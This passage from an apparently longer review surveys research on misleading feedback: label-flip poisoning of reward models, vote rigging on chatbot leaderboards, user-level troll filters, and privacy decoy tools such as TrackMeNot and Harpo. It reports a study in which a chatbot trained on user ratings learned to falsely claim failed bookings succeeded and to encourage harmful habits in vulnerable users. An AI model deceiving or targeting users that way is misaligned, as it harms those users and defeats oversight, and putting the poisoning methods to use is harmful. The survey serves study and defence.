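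An attacker can often get the same result by flipping fewer labels, because preference data is redundant. Kusaka and colleagues exactly solve the version of the problem in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In that version, the learned weights depend on the labels only through one total per feature. If length is the only feature, flipping three comparisons in which the answers differ by one unit of length has the same effect as flipping one comparison in which they differ by three. With thousands of features, an attacker has to match thousands of totals at once, so flipping fewer labels is possible only if there are many more comparisons than features.

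The experiments fit this account. Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8% to 13% on one of 73,907. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features, there was no reduction. Some of the reductions weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the original attack made answers from Llama-2 7B 108% longer, while the version with fewer flips made them 87% longer. For the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the increase fell from 55% to 27%.

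Larger models were again not consistently more resistant. On the largest dataset, the original attack lengthened answers more in Llama-2 13B than in the 7B version, although the results were too variable to be sure of the difference. On the middle dataset, the attack affected the 13B model slightly less. The attacker in these experiments could see the whole labeled dataset, and the theory assumes that the attacker knows how the reward model represents each answer, but few annotators would have either kind of information.

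Flipping labels is also more efficient than adding them. In the earlier example, with 16 honest labels for A and 4 for B, an attacker has to add 13 false labels to put B ahead but only has to flip 7, because each flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a similar contrast in recent research. One theoretical result shows that an attacker who adds comparisons may need many of them, while in another study, flipping a small, carefully chosen subset was enough to mislead training. Ordinary users can add ratings but cannot flip other people's, so they are limited to the less efficient attack.

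### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Researchers can also test false feedback on public leaderboards, which collect far more votes than most training experiments. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. To rank the models, the site fits the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, but it does not train a chatbot on the votes. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to cheat.

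The obvious way to cheat on a voting-based leaderboard is to identify a favored model from its replies and always vote for it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that 126 such votes would lift a model from 129th place to 128th, and that 1,246 would lift it fifty places. So few would be enough partly because the model had received only 2,443 votes in total. But the favored model appears in only about one contest in a hundred, so casting 126 votes would take roughly 12,600 contests.

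Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient approach in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Their attacker also votes in contests between other models, choosing the result that most helps the favorite. Voting against a close rival lowers the rival's score, and voting for a model that the favorite often beats raises the favorite's score. The two false labels in the earlier Borda example worked in much the same way.

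In the simulations, this strategy could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. With 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the total, it raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only in contests that included the favorite. Even when the favorite never appeared in the rigged contests, it rose by 5 or 6 places. In these simulations, the attacker knew which models were competing. In a smaller simulation where the attacker had to guess, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

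Simple defenses helped only partly. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes against a model that was strongly expected to win, but the more efficient strategies still raised the attacker's chosen model by at least 6 places. A check for repetitive voting removed 80% of the gain from the crudest strategy, in which the attacker abstains from every contest that doesn't include the chosen model. More varied voting was harder to catch. The team warned Chatbot Arena in September 2024. It ran its tests on a copy of the data, so the results do not measure how well the live site's defenses would have worked.

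*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and found that fewer than 2,000 false votes could raise many models by two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate. At the same rate, it would take about 100,000 false votes to manipulate the site's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. One person would struggle to cast that many, but a company with automated accounts that escape detection might not.

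Fleisig and colleagues also found a way to distort the ranking without false votes. People who want to help a model can ask questions in a language or subject it handles unusually well, then vote sincerely. In the simulations, this raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 extra prompts had an effect. A filter for false votes cannot stop this, because the votes are honest. The leaderboard would have to limit the weight given to any one kind of prompt.

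### When sincere ratings teach a model to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a system can learn to mislead people, whereas in the experiments above people misled the system. They repeatedly trained Llama-3 8B on ratings from simulated users, collecting new conversations after each round. None of these users was trying to damage the model, but some gave high ratings to harmful replies.

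In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user but hit an error the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem. Over several rounds, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The users rated the replies sincerely but lacked the information to judge them.

In another setting, Williams and colleagues divided people seeking emotional support into a majority who rewarded sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. At that share, a tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the minority. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity,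 and sometimes scored better.

The simulation probably made vulnerable users easier to identify than real ones would be. The team had another language model write background details implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Language models also supplied the ratings. The results show that a model can learn this kind of targeting in training when clear cues exist, but not how often real conversations contain such cues.

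Hillel and colleagues' attacker leaves a conspicuous record of similar prompts and ratings, but the vulnerable users in this experiment would have normal accounts and honest histories, so nothing in their records would lead a filter designed to catch liars to remove them. Raters could also produce this pattern deliberately, and Williams and colleagues list malicious steering as one possible source of such feedback. If those raters shared recognizable traits, the model might learn to behave badly mainly toward people who resemble them, and the company's average scores would hardly change.

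Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety training into each round reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filtering did not remove.

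## Filters tested on simulated and real hostile users

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and promised that it would get smarter as more people chatted with it. Users fed it racist and antisemitic statements, Tay posted similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. According to Fortune (2016), the trouble seemed to come at least partly from Tay repeating what people said to it, and Microsoft had apparently added no automatic filter for slurs. Repeating a sentence requires no learning, so the incident is weak evidence about training on ratings. It did make designers wary of learning from the public, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) still presented it as a warning.

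A filter for slurs would not stop someone who gives false ratings, because a thumbs-up contains no words to check. A user-level filter can check the rest of that person's record instead.

### Judging a label by its author's record

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a test of such filters, called SafetyMix, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. A classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using messages supplied and labeled by simulated users. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 written by paid workers. Half were ordinary, and half were deliberately hard to classify, such as insults without swear words. Each training set had only 200 messages, from about 20 users. Half of these users were helpers, who supplied ordinary messages with correct labels, and the other half were trolls.

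All the filters start by dividing the training data into several parts, training a model on all but one, and comparing its predictions with the labels in the part left out. Example removal drops every label that disagrees with the prediction. User removal discards everything submitted by anyone with too many disagreements. Another method discards all the data from the worst users, then drops suspicious labels from the remaining users.

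Suppose the model predicts the correct label 80% of the time. Example removal would lose 20% of the honest labels and keep 20% of the false ones. Suppose instead that each user submits ten labels, and the filter removes anyone who disagrees with the model on five or more. An honest user averages two disagreements and has about a 3% chance of being removed. A troll who flips 80% of labels averages 6.8 and has about a 94% chance. These figures assume that the model's mistakes are independent and that the trolls have not already corrupted the model.

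Ju and colleagues also designed a combined trust score, which avoids an all-or-nothing decision about each person:

trust in a label = α × (probability the model gives that label) + (1 − α) × (average probability it gives the user's other labels)

With α at 0.5, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 60% scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 90%, but only 0.45 if they average 30%. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and drop it in the second.

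The table shows the trained classifier's error rate on correctly labeled messages. Guessing would give 50%.

| Type of troll | No filter | Example removal | User removal | User and example removal | Trust score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard: flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master: flips 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
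| Lazy: labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe: marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe: marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight: submits only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Standard trolls made about 40% of the labels false and raised the error from 4% to 31%. Removing examples cut the error to 19%, and removing both users and examples cut it to 12%. Even perfect removal left an error of 8%, because the classifier then had less data.

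User removal alone did worse than example removal against standard trolls, at 23%. These trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, so removing them also discards good examples, which matters when the classifier has only 200. A user's record helped most when the filter also checked individual labels.

Even when all users were honest helpers, removing users and examples raised the error from 4% to 5%. Against standard trolls, this method caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad.

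The simulated trolls also did not try to evade the filters. In the ten-label example above, someone who labeled nine messages honestly and lied about one would have only about a 7% chance of being removed, compared with 3% for an honest user. A filter based on users' records works best against people who lie often, and someone who wants to change only one answer doesn't need to lie often.

### Why hard unsafe messages defeated the filters

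Gaslight trolls submit only hard unsafe messages and label them all safe. Without a filter, they raised the error to 21%. Five of the six filters that Ju and colleagues tested raised it further, to between 28% and 38%. The sixth, which blends each label with the model's prediction instead of removing anything, also gave 21%.

The filters check labels against a model trained on the same pool of data. In this test, the helpers wrote only ordinary messages, so every hard unsafe message in the pool came from a troll and carried a false label. A model trained on that pool can learn to classify such messages as safe. Its predictions then match the trolls' labels, which makes the trolls appear reliable, and may conflict with the labels of honest users who mark similar messages unsafe. Example removal caught only 12% of the false labels, and 29% of the labels it removed were false. Ju and colleagues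 suggest part of this explanation, that the filters struggled because the data contained no correctly labeled messages of this kind and all the false labels erred in the same direction.

User removal produced the highest error, 38%, even though everything it removed was false and it caught 63% of the false examples. This result is harder to explain. One possible reason is that the filters also correct the small validation set used to decide when to stop training. If a misled model corrects that set, training may stop at a bad point even though the remaining training data is cleaner.

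Comparing a group's members with everyone else helps little if the group supplies nearly all the data on a subject. A few trusted labels on hard unsafe messages might have helped the filters more than any amount of extra data on ordinary messages.

### What real users did with BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. Ju and colleagues tested the trust score on 527 messages from 81 conversations on the site. It identified poor messages better than a filter that judged each message separately. However, the test covered only what people wrote to the bot, not how they rated it.

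Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 60,128 conversations, about a quarter, met that test. They call the cutoff "relatively arbitrary", and the share depends heavily on it. The share rises to 42% with a 2% cutoff and 47% with a 1% cutoff. Even at 5%, one flagged message is enough in any conversation with fewer than 20 messages, so the label covers users who swore once as well as those who persistently tried to corrupt the bot.

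Users could give each of the bot's messages a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. To check these ratings, Xu and colleagues had three paid crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority verdict. The crowdworkers judged 92% of liked messages to be good in standard conversations and 81% in adversarial ones. Unrated messages were also worse in adversarial conversations, where 77% were judged good, compared with 85% in standard ones. Most of the gap in liked messages may therefore reflect worse replies from the bot rather than dishonest likes. In both kinds of conversation, a liked message was more likely to be good than an unrated one.

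Negative ratings were much less reliable. The crowdworkers rated as good 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. The figure was 50% in adversarial conversations and 44% in standard ones, so hostile users cannot account for most of the disagreement. When users complained that a message was off topic or made no sense, those in adversarial conversations agreed with the crowdworkers slightly more often than other users did. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine.

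These figures are based on comparing users' ratings with the judgments of crowdworkers, who were strangers reading someone else's conversation, so none of them measures lying. A user whose mother has just died might flag a joke about funerals as inappropriate, while three crowdworkers see nothing wrong with it. The user's rating would then count as wrong, even though the user was in the best position to judge the joke.

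Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on the ratings, with and without a filter that removed users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions. Filtering raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, about a sixth of the way to the 88.8% reached by training on crowdworker labels instead. In a separate comparison on validation data, fewer than 2,000 crowdworker labels gave 82.5%, compared with 80.7% from about 80,000 unfiltered user ratings. Adding the user ratings to the full set of 19,312 crowdworker labels raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

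These comparisons favor the crowdworkers because other crowdworker labels served as the answer key. A reward model would lose points for learning something true about what users wanted if crowdworkers disagreed with it. Still, the results support the earlier case for paying for a small, carefully checked set of labels.

The updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, produced replies that crowdworkers judged good 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. During its training, Xu and colleagues discarded positive examples from people who had also sent unsafe messages. The gain came from the whole training method, so this filter's contribution is unclear. They also released a version of the data that excludes everyone who triggered a safety classifier even once in a conversation. A rule that strict may exclude many honest people, given how many conversations counted as adversarial at the 1% cutoff.

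### Feedback on newer models

Meta's more recent work relies less on filtering than BlenderBot 3 did. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that signals from users stayed noisy "despite extensive filtering", so they made the preferences of trained annotators the main reward. They now use predictions of users' behavior only to help rank candidate answers for the training data. They set this limit after a failed experiment with version 12, in which reward-model scores rose while real engagement fell.

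Many of the problems that Nie and colleagues found had nothing to do with trolls and would remain even if every dishonest user were removed. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learned to favor long answers over useful questions. As with Meta's heart emoji, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by identifying the activity without evaluating the reply.

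Some of Meta's ordinary data cleaning could also hinder an attacker. To keep the data varied, Nie and colleagues limit each character to 3% of the conversations and remove prompts that closely resemble one another. The prompts in Hillel and colleagues' attack were similar in this way, but Nie and colleagues do not report testing either step against attackers.

The team did test whether discarding disputed labels helps. Three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the team trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on all verdicts, including contradictory ones. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 70.6%. Discarding disputed labels therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, at least for a matter of taste such as how engaging a reply is.

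Han and colleagues, who kept adversarial examples in their data, found that their reward model's average scores for ten versions of Meta's chatbot correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. A company can therefore use such a model to check a new version before release without training the chatbot on its scores. False ratings could still skew that check, but training would not amplify the error.

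Some harmful feedback is sincere. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a real conversation in which a user got a chatbot to break its safety rules and then praised its replies. A safety check on the replies would be more likely to catch this than a filter designed to detect lies.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, designed a user-level filter for the screens on which ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. A company can't easily test these users with questions whose answers it already knows, because the users choose the questions. Cai and Li instead take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Their formula for a user's choices is

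P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. The algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, without reading the questions or answers.

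Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, then dropped the 20% who seemed least attentive. On one set of prompts, this raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model from 63% to 67% with one mix of users and from 58% to 64% with another. On a second set of prompts, the gains were six points and one point. When both answers came from the same model, attentive users could not be distinguished from careless ones, and filtering did not improve the results.

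The formula describes careless people, not hostile ones. Someone who always picks the worse answer would choose the stronger model less than half the time, and the filter would probably remove them. But someone who lies about a single subject and answers everything else honestly would look attentive. An honest person might look careless if they prefer the weaker model's shorter replies or mostly ask about subjects that model handles well. Cai and Li's main results assume that all attentive users favor the stronger model equally often on average. When this is false, they suggest grouping similar users first.

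*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) compares people who judged the same pair of answers. It jointly estimates each person's reliability and the true preference it assumes they share, and gives reliable people more weight. This method suits paid annotators better than chatbot users, who rarely see the same answers as anyone else. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to help train a reward model on noisy feedback. The SafetyMix filters lacked this kind of outside information.

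None of these newer studies tests a user-level filter on real people who deliberately gave false ratings to a current chatbot. Such a test would need users whose motives the researchers knew, such as people paid to mislead the system in any way they like.

### Who else gets removed

Like the robust methods described earlier, most of these filters treat disagreement as a warning sign and can remove honest people with unusual views. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a defense for chatbot leaderboards that flags voters whose preferences differ from the usual pattern, on the assumption that honest voters like similar models. The paper also suggests limiting how often each account can vote, perhaps to the median for ordinary users, but that limit would restrict the more active half of honest voters as well as the attackers.

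Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured how often common filters remove the wrong people. They needed datasets that identified spammers (people who answer carelessly or dishonestly to get paid) and kept their answers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. In one, 123 people, 19 of them known spammers, had rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 online workers, 40 of them known spammers, had answered a survey about their working lives.

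Fleisig and colleagues tested three filters that score people partly or wholly by how well they agree with others. On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. On the safety ratings, two filters beat that assumption, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, and they did best at around 2% to 4%. The researchers recommend removing less than 5%, because beyond that point every filter pushed the average answer away from the honest annotators' average. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of opinion in the data.

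Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's. Those who stood out were unusually repetitive, whereas filters often expect spammers to answer at random. In simulations, a spammer who always chose the most common answer agreed with other people often enough to escape most of the filters. An honest person with a minority opinion agrees with others less often and so is more likely to be removed. Cai and Li may have been able to drop 20% of their users safely because a single reward model supplied all the attentive choices in their simulation, so there were no honest dissenters to remove.

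Using a language model to check ratings may carry a similar risk. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users supply information that language models miss. If so, dropping ratings because they differ from a model's will discard some of the most useful feedback.

*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to protect minorities by using annotators' backgrounds to estimate a separate answer for each group. Annotators who disagree with the majority can still count as reliable if they agree with their own group. In simulations, *NUTMEG* recovered the right answers for both a majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data. Its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values and were about as accurate for the minority as for the majority. Older methods could mistake the same competent minority annotators for poor ones.

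The method has trouble when few members of a minority have answered a question, since one or two unusual answers could reflect a shared view or be spam. It may also protect a coordinated group that poses as a minority. To use it, a chatbot company would need to know which group each user belongs to, and some people send false signals to keep that kind of information private.

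## Measured effects of obfuscation tools, compared with robust learning

Browser extensions can automatically send false signals for people who want to keep their interests private. TrackMeNot sends decoy searches, AdNauseam clicks on ads, and Harpo visits decoy pages that a learning algorithm picks. Some researchers have tested these tools by trying to separate the decoys from the user's real activity. Others have checked whether the decoys change what a company infers about the user.

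### Decoy searches

*On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2010) examines the source code of TrackMeNot, an extension that sends decoy searches to search engines. The extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It picks one at random, sometimes shortens it or adds quotation marks, and submits it. It also collects words from the results pages, including those for the user's real searches, and swaps them into the list, so the decoys should gradually resemble the user's interests more closely. To imitate a human user, it sends some decoys in bursts and clicks on some results, but not on ads.

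TrackMeNot is designed to hide a user's profile, the overall pattern of interests that a search engine could infer from months of searches. It can't protect someone who types their own name or phone number into a search.

Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides real searches among decoys, using the search histories of 60 people from logs that AOL released in 2006. They replayed each person's last month of searches in a browser running the extension. They trained standard classifiers on the person's previous two months of searches and on 42,334 decoys from a separate copy of the extension. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. These averages use the best result from three classifiers, and a search engine would not know in advance which would perform best.

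At those rates, if a user sent 100 real searches and 10,000 decoys, the search engine would end up with about 49 real searches and 2 decoys. Those 49 searches would give nearly the same profile as the full 100 if the classifier recognized every topic equally well. But it learns from words the person has searched for before, so it would probably miss searches about a recent diagnosis more often than searches about an old hobby.

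Sending more decoys did not hide one user's searches any better. Peddinti and Saxena varied the rate from a handful of decoys an hour to ten a minute, and one classifier found 56.25% of the real searches every time. All the results for this user are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the test may have involved only 16 real searches. The user's own search history mattered much more than the decoy rate, since classifiers trained on a different person's searches found none of the real ones.

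The test may have overstated how easy the decoys were to spot. The real searches dated from 2006, while the decoys came from news feeds several years later, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by the news events they mentioned. Peddinti and Saxena argue that most searches do not depend on the date, but headlines do. However, a search engine may have years of a user's history instead of two months, which could make decoys easier to spot in practice.

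The developers of a later version of TrackMeNot argued that no feature would let a search engine tell its decoys from real searches. Balsa's doctoral thesis, *Chaff-based profile obfuscation* (2019), points out that the developers had used general-purpose bot detectors instead of training a classifier on TrackMeNot's own searches. The developers had also found that a search engine included the decoys in the profiles it showed to users. This is evidence that the search engine did not remove the decoys, though it might have been able to. According to *The search engine deceiver* (2025), TrackMeNot still runs in Firefox but has not been updated since November 2019, while classifiers have improved greatly.

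Decoy searches may not change what a search engine infers about a user, even if nobody removes them. *Evaluación de protección de privacidad de una herramienta de navegador web* (Estrada and Rodríguez, 2014) considered identification, in which an observer notices that someone's interests differ from the population's, and classification, in which the observer assigns the person to a group, such as an age band or a gender. The researchers took 50 frequent searchers from the AOL logs, added one TrackMeNot decoy for each real search, and sorted all the searches into 602 categories.

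They measured protection against identification in two ways. One was entropy, which is high when a person's searches are spread evenly over many topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of searches on topic i. The other was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's profile is from the population's average profile, with shares aᵢ:

D = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / aᵢ)

With the decoys, entropy rose by 14.58% on average and divergence fell by 20.17%, so the profiles looked more ordinary. But almost no profile moved to a different age or gender group. Estrada and Rodríguez then replaced the general news feeds with sports news, hoping to make women's profiles look male. The profiles moved in that direction, but not enough to change their classification. *Evaluation of a Query-Obfuscation Mechanism for the Privacy Protection of User Profiles*, a companion study by Estrada-Jiménez,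 Rodríguez and colleagues, used a measuring tool called PrivMeter and also found that TrackMeNot helped considerably against identification but not enough against classification.

Estrada and Rodríguez suspect that the random decoys spread over so many categories that they barely affected any of them. In their test, a single day's decoys fell into about 140 categories, and the mix hardly changed over five days. An observer could therefore learn the usual mix and subtract it.

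### Scattered decoys and aimed ones

Suppose a user makes 100 searches, 60 about one illness and 40 spread evenly over 49 other topics. A thousand decoy searches spread evenly over all 50 topics add 20 to each. The illness then has 80 searches and each other topic has about 21, so the illness still stands out.

An observer who knows how the tool spreads its decoys can also recover the original share. Let ρ be the decoys' share of all searches, and d the share of decoys that concern a given topic. If p is the topic's true share of the user's searches, its observed share is

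q = (1 − ρ)p + ρd

Solving for p gives

p = (q − ρd) / (1 − ρ)

In the example, ρ is 0.909, d is 0.02 and q is 0.0727, so p is 0.60, the original figure. Randomness protects the user slightly, because decoys are not spread perfectly evenly across topics. With 1,000 random decoys, a topic typically gets about 4 more or fewer than its expected 20. That typical variation would reach 60 with about 184,000 decoys.

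Aimed decoys hide the user's topic better with far less traffic. If the user sends 60 decoys on each of five other topics, 300 in total, six topics have about 60 searches each. An observer who can't tell decoys from real searches then has a one-in-six chance of guessing the right topic. With ten other topics, the user would need 600 decoys and the chance would fall to one in eleven.

Measuring by entropy would reverse the ranking of the two strategies. The original searches have an entropy of 3.22 bits. The scattered decoys raise it to 5.58, close to the maximum of 5.64 for 50 topics, while the aimed ones raise it only to 3.28. Yet the illness is still easy to identify among the scattered decoys. A profile with high entropy can look ordinary to an observer who never tries to remove the decoys. Balsa criticizes several privacy measures, including divergence from the population's average, because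 they assume such an observer.

Balsa also shows how a tool can waste decoys by following too simple a rule. Part of TrackMeNot's later design is to make one decoy topic appear as often as one real topic. An observer who knows this has a one-in-two chance of guessing which is real, however many decoys the tool sends. Another design adds decoys only to topics on which the user searches less than average, so every search on the remaining topics must be real. A tool that always made the profile as different as possible from the original might give no protection, because an observer who knew the rule could use it to recover the original.

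Aimed decoys have other weaknesses. If the user chose five new topics at random each month, there would be a 57% chance that the illness was the only topic to stand out in two consecutive months. Keeping the same five topics avoids this problem, but an observer with searches from before the decoys began could still identify the illness. Large numbers of decoys can also reveal that someone is using a tool, because no person searches that often on so many subjects. The decoy topics also have to be believable without causing new problems. Peddinti and Saxena mention criticism that TrackMeNot might search for things like drug use or bombings.

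### Decoys in Google's interest profiles

*Your Interests According to Google* (Degeling and Herrmann, 2016) tested decoys on Google's profiles of users. At the time of the main tests, Google listed the interests it had inferred about people even if they had not logged in. Degeling and Herrmann collected links that 506 Reddit users had posted, about 96 per person, and had an automated browser visit each person's links as if they were a browsing history. About 83% of the visits contacted one of Google's servers. Google assigned each simulated user about 16 interests on average, from about 8 of its 24 broad categories.

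The researchers then added decoy pages. They chose some at random from a web directory and others from sites likely to trigger interests that the user probably did not have. One version of the second method selected sites that had triggered those interests when the browser visited them alone, and another used probabilities from the full browsing histories. The table shows the average number of broad categories that appeared or disappeared compared with the original profile.

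| Pages visited | New categories | Lost categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same links three months later, no decoys | 1.29 | 1.84 |
| 25 random decoys added | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 25 decoys from sites tested alone | 2.29 | 1.65 |
| 25 decoys chosen by probability | 2.11 | 1.78 |
| 50 decoys from sites tested alone | 2.67 | 1.64 |

Visiting the same links again three months later, without decoys, changed 3.1 categories on average. With 50 decoys, which made up about a third of all visits, 4.3 categories changed, so the decoys accounted for only about 1.2 of the changes. Without the comparison visit, Degeling and Herrmann would have attributed all 4.3 changes to the decoys, overstating their effect more than threefold.

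No set of decoys removed more categories than disappeared over time without them. The decoys added false interests but left the real ones about as visible as before. That might help a user who wants Google to be less sure which interests are real, but it would do little for someone who wants a particular interest removed.

Filtering probably does not explain the weak effect. Degeling and Herrmann found no evidence that Google tried to remove decoys, although their browser would have been easy to spot because it spent one minute on every page. Many of the Reddit links led to news sites, whose content changes often, so other browsing histories might give more stable profiles.

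### Automatic clicks on ads

AdNauseam is an ad blocker that also makes decoy clicks. *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, by its creators Howe and Nissenbaum, explains that the tool finds the ads on a page, can hide them from the user, and clicks on some of them in the background. The user sets the chance that it will click on each ad, from 0 to 100%. The decoys are meant to make it harder for ad networks to infer someone's interests from their genuine clicks. People who hide all ads have no genuine clicks to protect, so for them the decoys mainly pollute the networks' records and serve as a protest, since advertisers generally pay for each click.

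In their 2017 evaluation, Howe and Nissenbaum visited between 15 and 85 popular sites, depending on the test, with AdNauseam, with other blockers and with no extension. They measured how many outside companies the browser contacted, how fast pages loaded and how much memory it used. AdNauseam did better on all three measures than AdBlock Plus or no extension. It did worse than uBlock Origin, the blocker it builds on, because it has to download ads before it can click them.

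These results are about AdNauseam as a blocker. Howe and Nissenbaum left it to future work to find out whether ad networks register the decoy clicks and whether the clicks change anyone's profile. They note that some clicks might not register, because AdNauseam protects users from malware by not running the code that comes back after a click, and some ad networks may count a click only after that code has run.

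According to Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling*, which cites MIT Technology Review, AdNauseam's creators later ran tests in which Google did not filter out most of the tool's clicks. This suggests that Google counted them, but they might still have little effect on the user's profile.

### Letting an algorithm choose the decoys

*Harpo* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to choose decoy pages. It converts the text of each page the user visits into a list of 300 numbers. A neural network takes the lists for the 20 most recent pages and picks one of 193 kinds of shopping page. The browser then opens a page of that kind in a hidden tab. In training, the network is rewarded when its choice makes the tracker's profile of the user less accurate.

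Real trackers respond too slowly to train Harpo on them directly. Oracle's data service, for example, took about two days to update a person's list of interests. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected trackers' responses to 10,000 artificial browsing histories and trained models to predict those responses. They then trained Harpo to mislead the models.

The team then tested Harpo on the real trackers, using 100 artificial histories of 100 pages each, with about one decoy in every ten pages. They compared it with simpler ways of choosing decoys. They counted an interest as false if it did not appear when the same simulated user browsed without decoys.

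| How the decoys were chosen | False share of Oracle's listed interests | Average bid for 1,000 ad views |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 0% | $0.29 |
| Random ad links, standing in for AdNauseam | 12.85% | $0.35 |
| Random pages from Mozilla's TrackThis list | 32.67% | $0.26 |
| Random shopping pages | 33.10% | $0.49 |
| Shopping pages weighted by their average effect | 31.27% | $0.60 |
| Harpo | 43.24% | $1.82 |

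Random shopping pages had about three-quarters of Harpo's effect on Oracle's list, so Harpo's learning algorithm added only about 10 percentage points. The algorithm made a much bigger difference to advertisers' bids. Zhang and colleagues treat a higher bid as a gain in privacy because it suggests the advertiser has misjudged what the user wants to buy.

The abstract reports that Harpo outperforms existing tools by up to 16 times. That figure comes from the increase in the share of high bids, which was 43.3 percentage points for Harpo and 2.7 for the AdNauseam stand-in. The stand-in visited random links from a collection of ads, whereas the real AdNauseam clicks ads on the pages its user visits, so the comparison does not measure how well AdNauseam works.

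As in the Google study, the decoys added more interests than they removed. On average, Harpo made 5.22 changes to Oracle's list of interests, adding 3.89 and removing 1.33. More than half of the interests on the list still came from the user's real browsing.

Harpo also worked best against the kind of tracker it had trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to mislead Oracle and then tested it on advertisers, bids roughly doubled, compared with a sixfold rise when it had trained on advertisers. With browsing histories from 100 real AOL users, it made 45% of the listed interests false and raised average bids from $0.09 to $1.71. Those histories were about 15 years old when the team used them, and the team had also designed the artificial users from the AOL logs. The TrackMeNot tests drew on the same logs, so much of the evidence on these tools depends on how people used the web in 2006.

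Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on histories with and without decoys to see whether a tracker could detect Harpo. Harpo gave better privacy than the other methods at the same risk of detection, although random shopping pages came fairly close. More decoys improved privacy but made detection easier. This classifier labeled whole histories, whereas Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers labeled individual searches, so the results do not show which tool's decoys are harder to detect.

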